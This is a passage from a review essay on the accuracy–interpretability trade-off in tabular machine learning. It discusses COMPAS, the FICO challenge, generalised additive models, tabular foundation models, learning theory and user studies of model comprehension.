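Correcting a model may even lower its score on a fixed benchmark. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained an additive model with some interactions to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. The model predicted a lower risk of death for asthma patients, because the hospitals had treated them more aggressively and more of them survived. Doctors who see this pattern can remove it before anyone uses the model to decide who can safely go home. But the test patients came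 from the same hospitals, so the corrected model might well score worse on them.

### Evidence for little or no loss

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS. The short rule list that CORELS learned from Broward County records predicts new arrests correctly about two thirds of the time, roughly as often as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, needed even less information. They used records of 7,214 people from the same county, and their smallest model had two features, age and number of prior convictions:

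| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries, seven features | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, seven features | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression, two features | 66.8% |

The differences are within the margin of error. But the company that sells COMPAS replied that its risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the questionnaire serves other purposes. If so, COMPAS is not a complicated model, and its result shows little about how much complexity can improve accuracy. The support vector machine is a better test of that, although it used only the same seven features. The simple models also had an advantage because the researchers trained them on Broward County records, whereas COMPAS was developed elsewhere.

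The data also have a serious fault. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that ProPublica's reporters had applied the two-year follow-up rule inconsistently. They kept people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had been arrested again. This raised the apparent rate of new arrests from about 36% to 45%. With the lower rate, a model that predicted no arrest for everyone would be right 64% of the time. An arrest is also an imperfect sign of a crime, since it depends partly on where the police patrol. The Florida results therefore support the claim that a short model can match COMPAS, but they are weak evidence that either predicts crime well.

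In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO provided another test by organising a competition with several universities and Google. Contestants received data on about 10,000 applicants for credit secured on their homes. They were supposed to train a black box to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments, and then explain the model. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, Rudin and Radin (2019) report that neural networks and simpler models differed by less than 1% in accuracy, within the margin of error.

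Rudin's team therefore submitted an interpretable model. It sorted the features into groups, such as those about missed payments, turned each group into a small risk score and combined the scores into a final probability. FICO gave the team a special award, although an IBM team won the competition. The result shows that a black box was unnecessary for this dataset. But one of the 23 features summarised other risk markers, so part of the modelling had been done before the contestants started.

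Broader comparisons, mostly of additive models, have had similar results. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This supports Rudin's general claim more than her scoring-system challenge, because a reader can inspect each curve in an additive model, but few people could add up the heights of 20 curves in their head.

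*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews 143 papers that tested both kinds of model, on a total of 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more cases and more features, although this advantage narrowed over time. When a paper tested several versions of a model, the review recorded the best one, which favours the kind of model with more versions. Many papers also failed to describe their neural networks fully, so it is hard to tell how good those networks were.

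*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites earlier work by the statistician David Hand, who showed that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. A simple model that does this can still make considerably more mistakes. Suppose "predictive power" means the reduction in errors compared with always predicting the most common outcome. If that baseline is wrong 40% of the time, a complex model 10% and a simple one 13%, the complex model cuts the error rate by 30 percentage points and the simple one by 27. The simple model then has 90% of the complex model's predictive power but makes 30% more mistakes.

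### Where simple models fall behind

The loss varies greatly from one table to another. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, compared logistic regression and decision trees with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. They used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, with recall, the share of positive cases that the model flags:

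$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the clinic's model flags 50 patients, 30 of whom miss their appointments, and another 30 misses go unflagged, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.55. The table shows macro F1, which calculates this score for each class and takes the average, so rare classes count as much as common ones:

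| Dataset | Cases | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Income | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Bank customers leaving | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Gestures | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

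Logistic regression nearly matches XGBoost on credit risk but does much worse on cars, forests and gestures. A decision tree recovers most of the loss on cars and forests, so the choice of simple model matters a great deal. If an analyst picks the better of the two for each dataset, the loss relative to XGBoost is 0.015 to 0.042 on five datasets, 0.098 on forest cover and 0.190 on gestures. However, a tree that separates several kinds of forest in more than half a million cases may be far too large to read, so its score does not prove that a small tree would do as well.

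The pattern fits Rudin's view that noise favours simple models. Loan repayment depends on events that no application form records. The car ratings, however, come from a fixed set of rules, so they contain no noise for a model that can express those rules.

The choice of measure can also change how large the loss looks. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), an earlier paper by Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, logistic regression was 80.8% accurate at predicting which bank customers would leave, and XGBoost was 86.1% accurate. The gap is about 5 points in accuracy but 15 in macro F1. About four in five customers stayed, so logistic regression was hardly more accurate than predicting that everyone would stay. The decision tree's F1 score of 0.735 was only slightly more than one standard deviation below XGBoost's 0.750, so that difference may be due to chance.

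XNNTab, the method that both papers introduce, is a neural network designed to close the gap. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the first one's internal signals into separate features. A program then looks for a short rule describing the cases that activate each feature most, such as "aged 20 or under and works less than 25 hours a week". The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. XNNTab scored 0.878 on forest cover and 0.634 on gestures, far above logistic regression. But a forest prediction uses 115 active features on average, and the rules describe them incompletely. In the income data, the rules Elhadri and colleagues list cover 24% to 82% of the cases that strongly activate their features. They acknowledge that the rules are found post hoc, so XNNTab does not show that a fully readable model can match XGBoost.

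The strongest new rivals are tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and the TabICL network on which KernelICL builds. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. They tuned the conventional methods but used the foundation models as supplied:

| Method | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with 750 loans (nine datasets, no tuning) | Average error in predicted default rate |
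|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.700 | 1.42 points too low |
| TabICLv2 | 0.760 | 0.693 | 0.68 points too low |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.750 | 0.677 | 1.27 points too high |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.673 | 0.08 points too low |

TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers by risk better than logistic regression on all 14 datasets. On average, it gave the defaulter the higher risk in about 76 of 100 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, compared with 71 or 72 for logistic regression. This difference could matter to a large lender, and it counts against any claim that simple models always match complex ones on noisy data.

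But logistic regression predicted the average default rate most accurately, and a bank needs that rate when it sets aside money for losses. TabPFN-3 underestimated it on every dataset. Baesens and colleagues point out that a lender can recalibrate the predictions afterwards, and that the bias matters less if the lender only needs to rank applicants. Their comparison left out additive models, small trees and scoring systems, which are the strongest interpretable competitors. A scorecard that gives separate points for different ranges of income can fit a curve that plain logistic regression misses.

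Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, did include an EBM. They measured accuracy on four collections of classification datasets, with at most 1,600 training cases for each dataset:

| Method | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
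| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The EBM stayed within a percentage point of CatBoost on three collections and was two points behind on the fourth. It trailed TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, and logistic regression trailed the EBM by 4.1 to 7.6 points. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy from interpretability therefore comes from using straight lines. The EBM did worse at predicting numbers. On 119 such datasets, it explained 56% of the variation on average, compared with 62% for CatBoost.

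Eisenberg and colleagues also developed a compromise called TICL³. It fits one linear formula to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole dataset, then corrects the formula for each new case using up to 400 similar training cases. TICL³ trailed TabICLv2 by 1.1 points on average. On ten datasets, the shared formula alone was 76.1% accurate, and correcting it for each case raised accuracy to 89.9%. A user can add up the contributions to a score but cannot see why the network selected those similar cases. KernelICL, which lost almost no accuracy when it replaced TabICL's last step with a readable one, has the same limitation.

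### Why theory allows a trade-off

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain why a loss appears in some comparisons and not in others. They do not try to define interpretability. They assume that someone has already decided which models count as interpretable, and ask what happens when an algorithm may choose only from those. The error on new cases has two parts:

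$$R(\hat f) = \underbrace{\min_{f \in \mathcal F} R(f)}_{\text{best model in the family}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - \min_{f \in \mathcal F} R(f)}_{\text{cost of choosing from limited data}}$$

*R* is the error on new cases, 𝓕 is the family of permitted models and *f̂* is the model that the algorithm chooses. The first part is the lowest error of any model in the family, and the second is how far the chosen model's error exceeds it. Removing models from the family can never reduce the first part and may increase it, because the best model may be among those removed. But it often reduces the second, because an algorithm with fewer options is less likely to pick a model that fits the training data only by chance.

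With invented numbers, the effect could look like this:

| Permitted models | Best possible error | Total error with 300 cases | Total error with 300,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 10% | 10% + 6% = 16% | 10% + 0.2% = 10.2% |
| Interpretable models only | 13% | 13% + 2% = 15% | 13% + 0.1% = 13.1% |

The restriction helps with 300 cases but hurts with 300,000. This agrees with Doohan and colleagues' review, in which neural networks did better on larger datasets. In these terms, Rudin's Rashomon argument is that the first part hardly rises for many noisy problems. The theory can't settle whether this is true, because it doesn't show how good the best interpretable model is for a particular task.

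Foundation models weaken the usual advantage of simple models on small datasets. They have already learned common patterns from other tables, most of them artificial, so they need fewer cases to predict well. With 750 loans, CatBoost's AUC was only 0.004 higher than logistic regression's, but TabPFN-3's was 0.027 higher. An analyst with little data can no longer assume that a black box will overfit.

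The theory also treats the data as fixed. If doctors correct a misleading feature after reading a model, both parts of the error can change, and the two families have to be compared again on the corrected data.

### Sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine interpretable methods for predicting numbers and seven for predicting one of two classes. The paper counts these as 16 methods, although four appear in both groups. It used 137 datasets for numbers and 79 for classes, all from a public collection. The study compared interpretable methods only with one another, so it cannot show how much less accurate they are than black boxes.

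Billa and colleagues split each dataset four times into 50% for training, 25% for tuning and 25% for testing. Each method had up to 50 tuning attempts and at most 300 seconds on a single processor core for its final training. The researchers limited ordinary decision trees to six levels to keep them readable. The study took more than 700,000 training runs.

The models ranked in a clear order when predicting numbers. EBMs did best, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. Next came additive neural networks and a linear model that included squares and products of the features. Nearest neighbours, single trees and plain linear models did worst. Billa and colleagues could partly predict this order from properties of the data, such as how closely the outcome followed a straight line. When they tested the models on outcomes in a range missing from the training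 data, the EBM, symbolic regression and the additive neural network still did best, while trees and the expanded linear model did relatively worse than before.

Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of methods for classification. The EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, which treats every feature as independent evidence, did poorly. The other five methods' results overlapped so much that none was reliably better. The number of cases, number of features, class balance and class overlap could not reliably predict which method would perform best on a new dataset. Billa and colleagues advise analysts to try several methods, which is consistent with the large differences between logistic regression and trees in the XNNTab comparison.

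The optimal trees were built with the version of GOSDT that takes its thresholds from a boosted model. They had far fewer nodes than ordinary trees but took about 100 times as long to train. The two kinds of tree had similar F1 scores, though the ordinary trees scored slightly higher. GOSDT also did less well when one class was rare, probably because, like SPLIT, it normally minimises the total number of mistakes.

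Billa and colleagues call the longer training time an "interpretability tax", and it also applies to the more flexible models. Additive neural networks were the slowest method in both groups, apart from symbolic regression, which used all the time available. A few extra minutes hardly matter to a hospital that trains a model once a year, but they might matter to a company that retrains thousands of models every night.

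The study counted tree nodes and nonzero coefficients, and only within families where such counts are comparable. It did not survey people on whether they understood the models. It also left out scoring systems with whole-number points, so it does not show how the models from Rudin's second challenge compare with the others.

### Whether people understand the models

Experiments with users support the preference for small models, but how easy a model is to follow depends on more than its number of rules or leaves. In *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave 69 people a survey of 98 questions about decision trees. The size and shape of the tree mattered, but how deep people had to go to find the answer mattered most. A large tree may therefore be easy to use when a patient's path ends after two questions. This supports the idea behind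 falling rule lists, which put the most urgent cases first.

A model's layout also affects how well people can use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table...* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees and rules with decision tables, which set out every combination of conditions in a grid. People using the tables answered more accurately, quickly and confidently. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) found that people understood unordered rule sets better than rule lists, in which each rule depends on the ones before it.

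In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the complexity of rule sets in several ways. People had to work out the model's answer, check an answer, or say whether a change to the input would alter the answer. Longer rule sets slowed them down, but new concepts slowed them down more. For example, the clinic could define "unreliable" as "missed an appointment last year and did not confirm" and use that word in its rules. The rules would look shorter, but readers would have to remember the definition. The same problem may affect models like the one Rudin's team built for FICO, which combines many features into named sub-scores.

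These studies mostly tested whether people could apply a model correctly. A receptionist who can calculate the clinic's score without mistakes may still not notice when the score is wrong.

### Whether people catch mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested how a model's presentation affects people's behaviour, in a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The models made nearly the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from the presentation.

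Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. Those who saw a clear model with two features were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely when they were good. The model priced some unusual apartments far too high, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients were worse at correcting these mistakes than people who saw a black-box model.

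The researchers suspect that people overlooked the strange combination of rooms because the coefficients gave them too much to take in. Drawing attention to the unusual features helped. A nurse concentrating on adding up a patient's points from a table could similarly miss an obvious sign that the patient did not fit the usual pattern. A hospital could reduce this risk by having the software flag unusual combinations of features before it shows the score.

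Rudin and her colleagues reply that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, but does not itself create trust. This answers critics who judge interpretability by whether users follow the predictions more often, since people should not follow a bad model. It answers the apartment experiment less convincingly, because people there had everything they needed to distrust the prediction and still did not correct it enough.

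Overruling a model does not always improve the decision. Dressel and Farid found that groups of people recruited online predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS after reading only a short description of each defendant. Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, obtained similar results under the same conditions. But the algorithms did better on three other datasets, especially when people were not told after each case whether they had been right. Judges seldom get such immediate feedback. A judge who can see exactly how a score is calculated may therefore still make it less accurate by adjusting it, unless they know something important that it leaves out.

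The participants in these experiments were mostly laypeople who judged one case at a time. Rudin's main examples are of experts who examine a whole model before anyone uses it, such as the engineers who corrected New York's grid data. An expert with several weeks to study a model can find a strange pattern, trace it to the data and remove it, whereas someone pricing an apartment in a minute cannot. But Rudin's examples had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the same faults an equally careful team would have found with a black box and post-hoc explanations.
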